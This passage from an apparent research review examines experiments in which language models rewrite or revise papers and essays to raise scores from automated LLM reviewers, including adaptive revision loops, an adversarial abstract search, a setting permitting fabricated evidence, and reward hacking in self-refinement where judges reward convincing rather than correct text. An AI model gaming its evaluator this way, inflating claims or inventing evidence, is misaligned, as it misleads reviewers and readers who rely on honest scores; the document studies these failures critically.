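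Emphasis on the reported evidence and the boldness of novelty claims affected the overall score most. Emphasizing the evidence more raised the score by 0.29 points on average, and emphasizing it less lowered the score by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised it by 0.19, and more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. Averaged over all six features, the shifts were +0.16 and −0.14. The effects varied widely across combinations of rewriter, reviewer and prompt. The largest gain for a single combination was 0.93, while in other combinations the score moved in the opposite direction from the one intended. With some reviewers the change appeared mainly in the contribution rating and with others in the soundness rating, though neither should depend on how a paper frames the same evidence.

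Li and colleagues also report that low initial scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because a paper with an unluckily low first score will usually score higher the next time, even without rewriting.

### Second passes and reviewer guidance

Li and colleagues tested whether a second rewrite improves scores further, and whether guiding it with a review helps. They started from a joint rewrite that pushed all six features in the favorable direction. This produced substantial gains when Opus 4.8 wrote it and almost none when GPT-5.5 did. Applying the same prompt again to the rewritten paper brought further gains in some configurations, but these shrank after the second pass.

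A rewrite that responded to a review did not consistently beat a second pass without one, which is surprising given how much information a written review carries. This suggests that a capable writing model already produces much of what an automated reviewer scores highly, or that one guided pass is not enough to make use of the criticism.

### Searching over many versions

Kaneko's *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (January 2026) describes a search that changes only a paper's abstract. As Yang and colleagues summarize it, the method generates paraphrases, has an automated reviewer score the paper with each one, and uses the scores to guide the next batch. The reviewer returns only a score, with no written criticism. The search runs for 32 steps with 8 candidates in each, for a total of 256 abstracts and more than 2,000 model calls per paper. It is close to best-of-n selection,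 except that earlier scores can inform later candidates.

Yang and colleagues built a revision loop that edits the whole paper and uses the full reviews. In each round, their system does the following:

1. It reads three reviews of the current best version and extracts the recurring complaints and compliments.
2. It chooses among more than 20 general kinds of presentation-only edit and revises the paper.
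3. It obtains three new reviews.
4. A model acting as judge compares the new reviews with those of the original paper, estimating how far the praise and the criticism have shifted.
5. The revision becomes the new best version only if the judge finds a net improvement and a combined score, based mostly on the mean rating, beats the previous best.

The loop runs for at most eight rounds. Yang and colleagues ran it on more than 500 unpublished preprints with middling initial scores, using the ICLR 2025 review form. The average score rose from 3.80 to 5.27 with Claude Sonnet 4, from 4.18 to 5.42 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 5.12 to 6.03 with GPT-5-mini. The mean gain across the three models was 1.21 points, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

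A one-point gain is smaller than it seems on this form because the only possible ratings are 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a single step up from 3 adds two points. If a paper has three ratings of 3 and two of them rise to 5, its mean rises by 1.33. Most of the successful papers therefore probably moved up by about one category.

The same team also compared four methods on a smaller set of papers. The table gives the mean gain and, in brackets, the share of papers that gained at least one point.

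| Method | Effort per paper | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann's single rewrite | one rewrite after one round of reviews | 0.33 (30%) | 0.25 (28%) |
| Kaneko's abstract search, scaled down | 8 rounds of 3 abstracts | 0.46 (37%) | 0.27 (30%) |
| Whole-paper revision with fixed strategies | 8 rounds | 0.90 (53%) | 0.55 (42%) |
| Yang's adaptive loop | up to 8 rounds | 1.53 (87%) | 1.02 (73%) |

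More effort goes with larger gains, but the rows also differ in other ways. The abstract search edits far less text than the other methods, and it searched only 24 abstracts, compared with 256 in Kaneko's version. The two whole-paper loops used the same number of rounds and reviewer queries, so their difference comes from how the adaptive loop chooses edits and rejects the ones that fail. This may also be why guidance mattered more here than for Li and colleagues, since the adaptive loop could try an edit that answered a criticism and undo it if it failed.

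### Fresh reviews and transfer to other reviewers

If a rewriting loop's final score comes from the same reviews used to accept the final version, part of the gain is luck. Yang and colleagues don't state whether they collected new reviews for their main results.

Their data give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Scores from repeated reviews of the same text had a standard deviation of 0.28 for Sonnet 4, 0.10 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.19 for GPT-5-mini. For the mean of three reviews, the standard deviations are 0.16, 0.06 and 0.11. If all eight rounds produced equally good versions, the highest of the eight means would overstate the score by about 1.4 of these standard deviations, or 0.23, 0.08 and 0.16 points. These corrections are modest compared with the gains of 1.47, 1.24 and 0.91.

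This estimate covers only the variation between repeated reviews of identical text. A reviewing model may also react to a particular phrase in a way that other models would not, and a loop that keeps whatever raises the score will accumulate such phrases. To test for this, Yang and colleagues had the other models review finished papers from the main experiment. These transfer tests give fresh scores from held-out reviewers.

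| Guiding reviewer | Scored by Sonnet 4 | Scored by Sonnet 4.5 | Scored by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

The average gain on these papers was 1.42 when the guiding model also did the scoring and 0.88 when a different model did, so about three-fifths of the gain carried over. The rest may come from fitting the text to the guiding reviewer's quirks. Models may also prefer text they wrote themselves, which would matter here because the same model did the editing and the guiding. Baumann and colleagues also suspect such a preference, because their GPT rewrites tended to gain more from GPT reviewers than from Claude.

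The individual entries are less reliable than the averages. Sonnet 4's scores were easy to raise whichever model guided the revision, whereas Sonnet 4.5's scores rose by only 0.13 for papers revised for GPT-5-mini. All nine entries are multiples of one-fifteenth after rounding, which would be unlikely unless the test set was very small, perhaps five papers with three reviews each.

Changing the review form reduced the gains less than changing the model did. Papers revised under ICLR's form gained 1.20 points from Sonnet 4.5 on that form, 0.60 on the NeurIPS form and 0.53 on the form of ICML, another large machine-learning conference. The last two forms use a 1-to-6 scale, so the gains are 13%, 12% and 11% of each form's range.

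### A plateau just below acceptance

Yang and colleagues report that scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as tests on a single dataset. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. On the ICLR form, 5 is marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 is marginally above it, so changing the text alone brought these papers only to the borderline.

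This plateau is in the proxy score, whereas Gao and colleagues found a peak in the gold score. It is somewhat reassuring, because it means the automated reviewers still responded somewhat to missing experiments, however the paper was reworded. But eight rounds is a short search, and a stronger writing model might raise the score further.

The text of the reviews may explain why scores stalled. According to the judge model, praise became warmer in 86.1% of rounds, while criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that automated reviewers are easier to impress than to convince. A revision can always describe a strength more forcefully, but it can't supply a missing experiment, and a weak answer to that complaint may draw attention to it. Even so, criticism had become harsher in 15.8% of the rounds where the score rose.

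These figures depend on the judge, which was Sonnet 4.5 throughout. In one of the three conditions, the same model was also the editor and the guiding reviewer. On pairs of human reviews with clearly different ratings, the judge identified the direction of the difference in 85% to 97% of cases, so it is probably accurate enough to distinguish broadly between praise and criticism.

The loop accepted 30.8% of rounds overall. It accepted nearly half of the rounds with edits that changed how a reader would interpret the work and its place in the field, but only 27% to 30% of those with edits to surface features such as local wording and table format. Rounds usually combined several edits, and the system chose them for each paper, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one kind of edit.

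### Whether the science stayed fixed

Yang and colleagues had three people compare 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. The raters scored five aspects of each pair from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same). Experimental setup averaged 1.93 and method 1.87, but reported results averaged 1.60 and main claims only 0.97. By the team's own threshold, the revision preserved the content in 20 of the 30 pairs.

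The team considers this consistent with unchanged science and a changed narrative. That is fair for the methods, but a paper's quality also depends on how well the evidence supports its claims. If the main claims shift while the evidence stays the same, the claims have become either better or worse supported. The permitted edits included toning down overstated claims, which improves a paper, and presenting contributions more assertively, which may not. The audit measured how much the claims changed but not in which direction, so the flat gold line should be a band, since quality could have risen or fallen.

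In one case study, a paper proposed a new metric and tested it on two datasets. Sonnet 4.5 rated the original version 3 and the revised version 6, and its ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution each rose from 2 to 3. The original review said two datasets were too few. The new review praised the same two datasets as complementary, a description taken from the revised text, though it still mildly criticized the narrow scope. The experiments had not changed, so they did not justify the higher soundness rating.

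The new review may also have been right to drop a complaint about computational complexity. The original review objected that the paper didn't analyze it, and the objection disappeared after the system added an analysis to the discussion. Yang and colleagues count this among the weaknesses that vanished without any scientific change, but if the added analysis was correct, the paper had answered the criticism. The system also added a formal proposition restating a known bound, which arguably breaks the rule that equations and proofs stay unchanged.

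The reviewing models in this study would have passed an ordinary validation check. On 64 past ICLR submissions, their scores had correlations of 0.58 to 0.61 with the mean human rating, slightly above the best correlation used earlier for the best-of-n estimates. This agreement on unoptimized papers did not indicate how far the scores would move under optimization.

### Ten rounds and an unedited control

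Hatzel and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and found the smallest effect. They put their 984 language-technology submissions through ten rounds, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as reviewer, editor and checker of edits. In each round, the editor read one review and proposed one edit of a permitted type. If the checker rejected the edit, the paper went into the next round unchanged. Scores ran from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

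In the constrained setting, which forbade substantive changes, 36% of papers scored higher after ten rounds than at the start. An automated reviewer can give the same paper different scores, so the team also had the model review the unedited papers ten times for comparison, and 27% of these also had a higher score by the end than at the start.

| Setting | Lower score | Same | Higher score | Effect size d |
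|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits (control) | 28% | 45% | 27% | −0.03 |
| Prompt adapted from Baumann's | 25% | 44% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Fabrication permitted | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |
| Constrained edits | 22% | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |

In the control, gains and losses nearly balance, as they should if only chance is at work. Constrained editing raises the share of gains by nine percentage points and lowers the share of losses by six. The table doesn't show how many papers editing helped, because a small boost to every score and a large boost to a few could both produce these results.

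The effect size d is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and a value of 0.20 is small by convention. More than half of the unedited papers changed score, often by half a point, so the standard deviation is probably somewhat under half a point. That would make the average gain from ten rounds of constrained editing about a tenth of a point, which can still be statistically significant with 984 papers. The gain was larger for papers that the conference had rejected (d = 0.32, with 42% rising and 19% falling), perhaps because they had more room for improvement.

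Differences between the two loops help explain the contrast with the 1.21 points in the adaptive loop. Hatzel and colleagues' loop made at most ten single edits, while the adaptive loop could rewrite whole sections in each round. Their loop also could not undo an edit that lowered the score. This made it a weaker optimizer but a cleaner experiment, since the final score came from a fresh review and was not the best of several. Its reviewer was also noisier. With the prompt used in the loop, three reviews of the same paper by this model did not all give the same score for 79% of papers, so an editor acting on one review at a time was often responding to random variation.

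### Why fabrication helped so little

In the adversarial setting, Hatzel and colleagues let the editor invent evidence and improve the reported numbers. This no longer holds the science fixed, but the comparison is useful because invented results should be the easiest way to satisfy a reviewer who can't check them. As many papers gained in score as under constrained editing, but more papers lost, and the overall effect was half as large.

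The team offers two explanations without testing either. Edits to the method may have contradicted the rest of the paper, which the next review then penalized. The editing model's safety training may also have made it less likely to fabricate. The model almost never altered results or invented specific evidence, and nearly always added descriptions of further experiments or methods instead. The second explanation is incomplete, since describing an experiment that nobody ran is already fabrication. Contradictions seem more plausible, because a reviewer can see from the manuscript alone that a newly described experiment has no matching numbers in the tables.

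The result may also look weaker than it is, because about a third of the papers appear to be missing. The percentages for this setting fit a total of 660 papers exactly and can't come from the full 984. The effect missed the team's strict significance threshold of p < 0.001 (p = 0.004), but an effect of the same size on the full set could well have met it. Among rejected papers, the effect did meet the threshold (d = 0.24). These results show only that this editor made little use of its permission to fabricate, not that fabrication is ineffective in general.

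### Why a prompt based on Baumann's had no significant effect

The second row of the table seems to contradict the laundering experiment. Hatzel and colleagues adapted one of Baumann's prompts and found an effect of 0.07, which they report as not significant. They didn't investigate the reason, but their design differs from Baumann's in several ways that could explain the result.

Part of the contradiction comes from the significance threshold. The p-value of 0.012 would count as significant at the usual 5% level, and the effect is in the same direction as Baumann's. But the effect is also smaller than Baumann's. Baumann's gain of 0.45 on a 10-point scale corresponds to about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale, which a study of 984 papers would easily have detected.

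The most obvious difference is the amount of rewriting. Baumann and colleagues had the model write an entire new manuscript, while ten rounds of single edits leave most of the text unchanged. The models also differ, as Baumann's most effective rewriter was GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-35B is much smaller. The joint rewrites by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 show that, even between two leading models, the choice of rewriter can determine whether the gain is substantial or almost zero.

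Hatzel and colleagues also removed the instructions that invited substantive changes, such as adding missing content. If Baumann's gains came mainly from invented material, removing those instructions would explain the difference. The weak result with fabrication permitted is only weak evidence against this explanation, because that editor made little use of the permission. Yang and colleagues provide more helpful evidence. Their single-rewrite version of Baumann's method, in which Claude models rewrote whole papers, gained 0.25 to 0.33, so the effect is not peculiar to one team's setup. The extent of the rewriting and the strength of the model seem to be the best explanations, but only an experiment that varied them separately could confirm this.

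### The objection that clearer writing is a real improvement

We have assumed so far that a higher score for the same science is undeserved. An author could reply that the revised papers are better because readers understand them more easily. A reviewer who understands an experiment better may also rightly judge it to be sounder than it first appeared. On this view, automated reviewers should reward such revisions.

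Baumann and colleagues accept that language models can improve readability, but they reply that laundering involves no human oversight or new experiments and aims at the reviewer's preferences. They add that it makes papers more alike. After rewriting, the average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers, measured on numerical representations of the text, rose from 0.497 to 0.529. Greater similarity is a reasonable worry for science as a whole, but it doesn't answer the objection, because rewriting can make a paper clearer even if it also makes it more like other papers.

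Yang and colleagues agree that clarity can legitimately raise a score, but argue that the changes they observed go beyond it. The reviewer first judged two datasets insufficient, then praised them after the rewrite. It had adopted the paper's description of itself, without any new information about the datasets. The team also points out that surface polishing did worse than edits that reinterpret the work, although polishing should have helped most if clarity were the cause.

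Li and colleagues' results support this reply. One of their six features was the complexity of vocabulary and sentences. Simpler language changed the overall score by less than 0.01 on average and more sophisticated language by less than 0.02, while shifts in emphasis and in claims of novelty changed it by up to 0.35. Simple language isn't the same as clear writing, and greater emphasis on the evidence may help a reader find it. Still, if the reviewers mainly rewarded ease of reading, plainer sentences should have had a noticeable effect on the score.

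The transfer tests can't show whether rewriting made the papers clearer or exploited a weakness the reviewers share, because either could produce gains that survive a change of reviewer.

Yang and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between clarification and manipulation. The same edit to a related-work section can place a paper fairly or exaggerate its novelty, depending on whether the new framing matches the research. Hatzel and colleagues are also cautious about their result, because the constrained editor often restructured papers, which can make a real difference to a reader. They call for a study in which people review both the original and edited versions of many papers, but neither team ran one. If blinded experts raised their soundness ratings as much as the automated reviewers did, the objection would largely succeed. If they raised only their presentation ratings, that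 would mean the automated reviewers were giving higher soundness ratings for better prose.

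## Revision loops and what they repair

The rewriting experiments were designed so that the science could not improve. Many revision loops can also run a missing baseline or correct a calculation, so a higher score may reflect a better paper. The studies vary widely in how much evidence they collected beyond the score that guided the revision.

### Essays revised for a model judge

In an early experiment, described in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise 23 human-written college application essays five times each. A second copy of the same model, acting as the judge, scored each version from 1 to 10 on a rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style, and gave written advice for the next revision. Nobody trained either copy during the experiment, so any drift had to come from the text that passed between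 them.

The team used human ratings as the gold measure, hiring 23 annotators with a background in the humanities to score the essays on the same rubric. Three annotators rated each version, and none of them saw two versions from the same series of revisions. A fresh copy of the judge, called the "offline" judge, also scored each version without access to the earlier rounds.

When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, its scores for the originals were similar to those of human annotators. Its scores then rose and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation, where faults have a clear right answer. Human ratings on the other parts of the rubric stalled after the first revision or dropped in the last few, so the loop did little to repair other faults.

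In one essay, a student describes learning to lead a choral-speaking team, and the judge's feedback is to reflect more deeply on what the experience meant. The model adds two stock sentences about trust and collaboration to the end, along with a few stronger words such as "relentlessly" and "torrential", and the depth score rises from 7 to 9. The next revision leaves the text unchanged, but the depth score falls to 8 and the detail score falls from 9 to 7.

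The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores, although it used the same model and rubric as the judge in the conversation. The inflation therefore came from the shared conversation history and not simply from using a model as judge. Pan and colleagues tested this by giving each role either one or three earlier rounds. The scores from the judge in the conversation diverged from the human scores when both roles had the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the roles had different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though with only 23 essays per setting a real gap could have gone undetected.

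The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were higher than the human scores in the middle rounds, but the human scores then rose too. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models, both now old, are weak evidence for that.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It describes a loop that rewrote a system's prompt to raise its score from a model judge. The judge favored certain keywords, and the optimizer exploited this by making every explanation open with boilerplate full of them, much as in the production case that Wahi describes. The judge had seemed fairly reliable beforehand because it matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories that the developers used to tune it. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them 51.9% of the time.

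### How much the scores of papers rise

Three studies apply loops like this to research papers. Vats and colleagues gave AppliedScientist 25 rejected and 5 borderline-accepted ICLR papers with public code. In each of five rounds, the system could search the literature, change the code, run experiments and rewrite the manuscript. It kept all its earlier drafts and reviews, but the reviewer saw only the current manuscript. Pan and colleagues found no significant gap when the two roles had different histories, as they did here. Each paper took about nine hours and $65.

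*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a pipeline for empirical economics that runs regressions on existing datasets, drafts a paper, and adds analyses when its reviewer requests them. A person chooses the research question and decides whether to publish, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes and reviews the paper.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference with 100 human-written ICLR papers and model-written papers on the same topics. DeepSeek-R1 reviewed them all, and papers that averaged below 6 went back for revision, which could change only the text.

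| Loop | Papers | Guiding reviewer's score | Held-out reviewers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppliedScientist, best of five rounds | 30 | 5.37 → 6.53 | 5.50 → 6.15 |
| HLER, final draft | 12 | 4.8 → 6.3 | none |
| LLM-REVal, model-written, one round | 22 | 5.79 → 6.09 | 6.06 → 6.16 (mean of three models) |
| LLM-REVal, human-written, one round | 35 | 5.66 → 6.02 | not given |

The AppliedScientist gain looks larger than it is because each original paper is compared with its highest-scoring revision. Vats and colleagues list every round's score for ten randomly selected papers, which helps show how much of the gain comes from keeping the best of several noisy scores.

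| | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, ten papers | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

On these papers, the gain is 1.3 points at the best round but only 0.5 at the last. Scores for the same paper varied between rounds with a standard deviation of about one point. Even if all five versions were equally good and the variation were pure noise, the highest score would exceed the average by more than a point. Some of the variation must reflect real differences between versions, and Vats and colleagues report that the average over all 30 papers rose steadily. Still, 0.5 is probably a better estimate of the improvement than 1.16.

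One of the study's graphs exaggerates the rise for a different reason. Its round 0 is the average score from the conference's human reviewers, while every later point comes from the automated reviewer. The human average for the ten listed papers was 3.9, and the automated reviewer gave the same manuscripts 5.3. For these papers, the change of reviewer therefore adds 1.4 points before any revision. Another graph avoids this problem by starting from the automated reviewer's score.

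The held-out Stanford Reviewer also gave the revised papers higher scores. Its score rose for seven of the ten listed papers, fell for two and stayed the same for one. Vats and colleagues reasonably conclude that the revisions did not merely suit one reviewer, but their claim that the revisions improved the papers needs more support. The held-out gain of 0.65 is 56% of the guiding reviewer's gain, and about three-fifths of the gain carried over to other reviewers in Yang and colleagues' loop, which changed only presentation. A gain can therefore transfer to this extent without any new science. Vats and colleagues also leave unclear whether they chose the best revision for the Stanford figure by the guiding reviewer's scores or by Stanford's own. If they used Stanford's, that figure has the same upward bias.

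AppliedScientist revised papers under three conditions. In the first, the original human reviews guided the first round and the automated reviewer guided the rest. In the second, the automated reviewer guided every round, and the papers ended with nearly the same score as in the first. In the third, the system received only a fixed instruction to criticize and improve its own manuscript, and the score rose much less.

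Vats and colleagues attribute the difference to the reviewer's feedback, because the system had the same tools in all three conditions. But following a reviewer's comments would probably raise that reviewer's score even if the paper didn't improve. A better test would be to have the Stanford Reviewer score both the guided and unguided papers. It scored only the papers that started from human reviews.

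The gains in *LLM-REVal* may not come from the revisions. Papers were revised because they had scored low, so their scores would tend to rise on a second review anyway, and the study had no unedited control like Hatzel and colleagues' to measure this. The three held-out models provide a useful check because their scores weren't used to select papers for revision. Their scores for the model-written papers rose by 0.10, 0.19 and 0.00, an average of about a third of DeepSeek-R1's 0.30.

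Rewording could also account for much of the gain on human-written papers. In a separate test, Li, Gu and colleagues had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score by 0.25 points, from 5.69 to 5.94, while revising in response to reviews raised it by 0.36.

Every model-written paper in the simulation had reached the acceptance threshold of 6 by the third round, after at most two revisions. But a paper left the loop as soon as it reached 6, so each extra round gave it another chance at a lucky score.

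About 5% of the human-written papers never reached the threshold, even after five revisions. DeepSeek-R1's average score for them stayed between 5.5 and 5.7. Real ICLR reviewers had given these papers middling scores, and the conference had accepted one of them. Li, Gu and colleagues found that low-scoring human papers were disproportionately about bias, risk and limitations, and that human-written abstracts with more negative keywords tended to score lower. A loop that optimized harder against this reviewer might play down such findings, which would raise the score and make the paper less accurate.

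### Which weaknesses disappear

The most detailed evidence on repairs comes from AppliedScientist. Vats and colleagues divide reviewers' criticisms into execution-related weaknesses, such as missing baselines, thin evidence, unsupported claims and unclear writing, and idea-related weaknesses, meaning insufficient novelty or significance. The system resolved 128 of 150 execution-related weaknesses (85%) but only 2 of 18 idea-related ones (11%).

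The low figure for ideas partly reflects the system's instructions. The system had to keep the paper's central contribution and record a criticism as unresolved if answering it would mean replacing that contribution. Even so, a loop that worked mainly by persuasion might have done better on ideas, since bolder claims of novelty raised scores in the rewriting experiments.

AppliedScientist's reviewer may have been harder to persuade because it searched an index of about a million papers for earlier work. Fourteen novelty objections in the final reviews named specific prior work, and Vats and colleagues checked them. All 23 cited papers existed, and the team judged that they supported the objections. But in two cases, the "prior work" was an earlier preprint of the same paper. The team counted these objections as valid, although a paper's own preprint is a poor reason to call it unoriginal.

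The team had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers to estimate how often each kind of weakness matters. The model attributed 48% of the rejections to execution, 35% to the idea and 17% to both. If those figures are roughly right, a loop that perfected execution would still leave about half of the rejected papers with serious objections to the idea.

The success rate for execution-related weaknesses is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't say who judged a weakness resolved. Its discussion of which objections the reviewer "retains" suggests that a weakness counted as resolved once the reviewer stopped mentioning it. Reviews vary, so a fresh review of an unchanged paper would also omit some earlier complaints. The counts also may not cover all 30 papers, because the ten listed papers alone account for 75 of the 150 execution-related weaknesses and 13 of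 the 18 idea-related ones.

*LLM-REVal* checked whether complaints that disappeared after revision had been addressed. For the 22 revised model-written papers, GPT-5 sorted the original complaints into 133 that the reviewer raised again after revision and 117 that it didn't. Two of the study's authors then compared the relevant paragraphs for those 117 and counted a complaint as improved only if both agreed, which they did for 81 (69%).

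This is fairly good evidence in the loop's favor. Most of the dropped complaints matched an improvement that both judges could see, even though the revisions changed only text. The strict rule also did not count partial progress on the 133 repeated complaints. But in 36 of the 117 cases where the reviewer dropped a complaint, the judges did not both see an improvement. If the same share applied to AppliedScientist, its success rate on execution would fall from 85% to about 59%. The true figure could well be higher, because AppliedScientist can answer a complaint with a real experiment.

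Li, Gu and colleagues report 81 improvements out of 174 complaints, or 47%, after excluding 56 that no textual edit could resolve, such as requests for new baselines. By their own counts, 194 of the 250 complaints remain after that exclusion, which would make the rate 42%. Out of all 250, the rate is 32%. The two judges were also co-authors, and they looked only at passages connected with a complaint, so they would have missed most new mistakes elsewhere.

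Some revisions repair faults that rewording could not fix. Vats and colleagues print an automated review of a paper on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that a hidden trigger in an image makes the model fail. The reviewed manuscript appears to be an AppliedScientist revision. It corrects an earlier version that attributed the whole loss of image quality to the attack, although the trigger also covers a tenth of the image. The new analysis divides a 76.4% loss into 30.4 percentage points from the covered area and 46.0 from the attack. If this analysis is right, the revision made the paper more accurate by reducing its main result.

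The same review also lists new problems. The manuscript now proposes a defense that detects the attack perfectly, but the evidence comes from only 15 test queries. The reviewer notes small numerical inconsistencies between sections. A count of resolved weaknesses would include the corrected measurement but not these new problems.

Fixing a paper's weaknesses doesn't always raise its score. Among the ten listed papers, one on time series had all nine of its execution-related weaknesses resolved, but the guiding reviewer gave it 7 both before revision and at its best round. Another, on graph learning, had eight of ten resolved, and its Stanford score stayed at 5.2. A loop that kept only revisions with a higher score could therefore discard useful repairs.

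The separate ratings in HLER show a similar division between execution and ideas.

| Rating | First draft | Final draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.3 | 6.4 | +2.1 |
| Identification | 4.1 | 5.5 | +1.4 |
| Data quality | 5.4 | 6.1 | +0.7 |
| Policy relevance | 5.1 | 5.8 | +0.7 |
| Novelty | 5.2 | 5.5 | +0.3 |
| Overall | 4.8 | 6.3 | +1.5 |

In the first round, the reviewer asked for more robustness checks in 10 of the 12 runs, a clearer discussion of identification (how credibly a study separates causation from correlation) in 8, and better descriptions of variables in 7. Only the robustness checks necessarily require new analysis. Clarity improved most. The rating for data quality also rose although the datasets were the same, possibly because better descriptions made the data easier to judge.

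The overall score also rose more than the five separate ratings, gaining 1.5 points compared with their average gain of 1.0. It equalled the average of the five ratings in the first draft but was about 0.4 higher in the final draft, so the ratings of particular aspects of the paper don't fully account for the overall improvement.

Even if a revision loop fixed every complaint, the benefit would depend on the reviewer raising the right ones. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared AI and human comments on 20 computer architecture papers. The AI reviews covered a significant fraction of the issues that people raised, along with others that people had not. Some of the extra issues may be real faults that busy reviewers missed, and others may be trivial, but a loop that tries to satisfy its reviewer will spend effort on both.

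### Whether readers prefer the revised papers

The rewriting experiments left open whether people would also rate the reworded papers more highly. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this question. Its system first searches for a review rubric whose scores predict how many citations a paper will receive within a year. It then revises a paper to score well on that rubric, building on the best version so far for up to 120 iterations. The rewriting model may change only the text, and the software blocks edits to tables.

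With OpenAI's o3 model, the rubric score rose by 3.33 points for borderline papers, 2.98 for clearly rejected ones and 1.67 for accepted ones. The gain on borderline papers was only 1.24 without the learned rubric to guide the rewriting, and 1.46 without the search. Both parts therefore help raise the rubric score, but a revision loop with access to its scoring target should be expected to score higher.

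The human test is more informative. Machine-learning researchers and engineers, all with a relevant doctorate or working toward one, compared the original and revised versions of 364 papers without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair. A majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs (79%). All three preferred the revision in 174 pairs and the original in 12. About 74% of individual votes went to the revision.

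These results strongly support the claim that revising papers against a learned rubric can make knowledgeable readers think they are better. They also strengthen the objection that some of the score gained by rewriting is deserved, but they don't settle it, because participants chose the version they thought was better overall and did not rate soundness separately. A reader who finds a revised argument easier to follow may prefer it without checking whether it is right.

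The test also can't show when optimization should stop. It compared originals with revised papers but did not measure how readers' preferences changed during the search. An ordinary polish might have won as many votes as a long search, or readers might have liked an intermediate version best.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that citations, their target, are an imperfect proxy because they depend on the size of a field, the timing of a paper and its promotion on social media. They also cite Goodhart's law as a concern. A rewriting model guided by a rubric that predicts citations well may learn what makes a paper popular, which overlaps only partly with what makes it correct.

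### Correctness before and after revision

AppliedScientist, HLER, *LLM-REVal* and *APRES* all report higher scores after revision, but none compares the number of errors in the papers before and after. Their results can show that a revision loop addressed the reviewer's complaints, but not whether the papers became more correct overall.

AppliedScientist comes closest, because it runs real experiments. However, its reviewer is instructed to leave code audits to other reviewers, and the loop has no others. Suppose the reviewer asks for a stronger baseline and the system adds one with a bug that makes it perform badly. The manuscript would then contain the requested comparison and the paper's own method would look better, so the bug would raise both the score and the count of resolved weaknesses.

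In HLER, the same model writes and reviews the paper. Zhu and Wang call this a potential circularity and say that human reviewers or a different model would provide stronger evidence. Their case study of education and occupation among rural women in China illustrates the concern. It uses a regression that follows the same people across survey waves and relies on changes in their education. Most adults have finished their education, so there are few such changes, and lengthening the explanation doesn't add the missing variation. The reviewer's identification rating still rose from 3.2 to 5.8 over three revisions. The reviewer had asked for an event-study analysis and sensitivity checks, which may have justified part of that rise, but the manuscript also grew from 5,563 to 7,282 words and its clarity rating rose from 4.1 to 6.9.

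The model-written papers in *LLM-REVal* had a more basic problem because, to save time, the team had the writing model predict the experimental results instead of running the experiments. Revising the text could not make those results true, but it could make the analysis of them more coherent, and many of the 81 improvements may be of this kind.

The reviewer accepted 78% of these model-written papers in the first round, compared with 49% of the human-written ones. Two people independently compared the 15 topic-matched pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest lead in score. They preferred the human-written paper in 57% of their judgments and the model-written one in 33%, even though the team had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to disguise who wrote them. The sample is small and consists of original papers rather than revisions, but it shows how far this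 reviewer's scores could be from human judgments before any optimization began.

*APRES* tries hardest to keep the results unchanged but says it can't guarantee this. Despite the restrictions, the model might have altered a technical description so that it no longer matched the original experiment. The readers who preferred the revised versions had not been asked to check for such changes.

*XtraGPT* (2025) also uses reviewer scores as evidence of improvement. Its model revised 54 human-written papers, and the AI Scientist's reviewer scored them before and after. The paper cites evidence that this reviewer approximates peer-review judgments accurately. As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, though, accuracy on unrevised papers doesn't establish accuracy on revised ones.

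A program can check answers to maths problems, so experiments on them can separate persuasion from correctness in a way that none of the paper loops can. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports one such experiment, which involved training rather than revision. Gemma-3-12B, an open model, trained on its own judgments of its answers to grade-school problems. In three of five runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed at around 24%. In the other two runs, the acceptance rate fell slightly and accuracy again barely changed.

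A held-out judge would not have exposed the problem, because the answers had become more convincing to that model too. The held-out judge, Qwen3-4B, wrongly accepted 34.5% of incorrect answers before training and 62% to 64% afterwards in two of the three runs with inflated scores. Another reward came from a verifier that solved each problem without first seeing the proposed answer. The number of answers it accepted stayed within one of the number that were correct, and it wrongly accepted only about 0.5% of incorrect answers. Training with this reward did not reliably make the model more accurate, but it prevented the score from rising without an improvement in accuracy.

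The Stanford Reviewer is more like the second judge than the verifier, so it may have given AppliedScientist's papers higher scores only because they had become more convincing.

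## Training paper-writing models on reviewer scores

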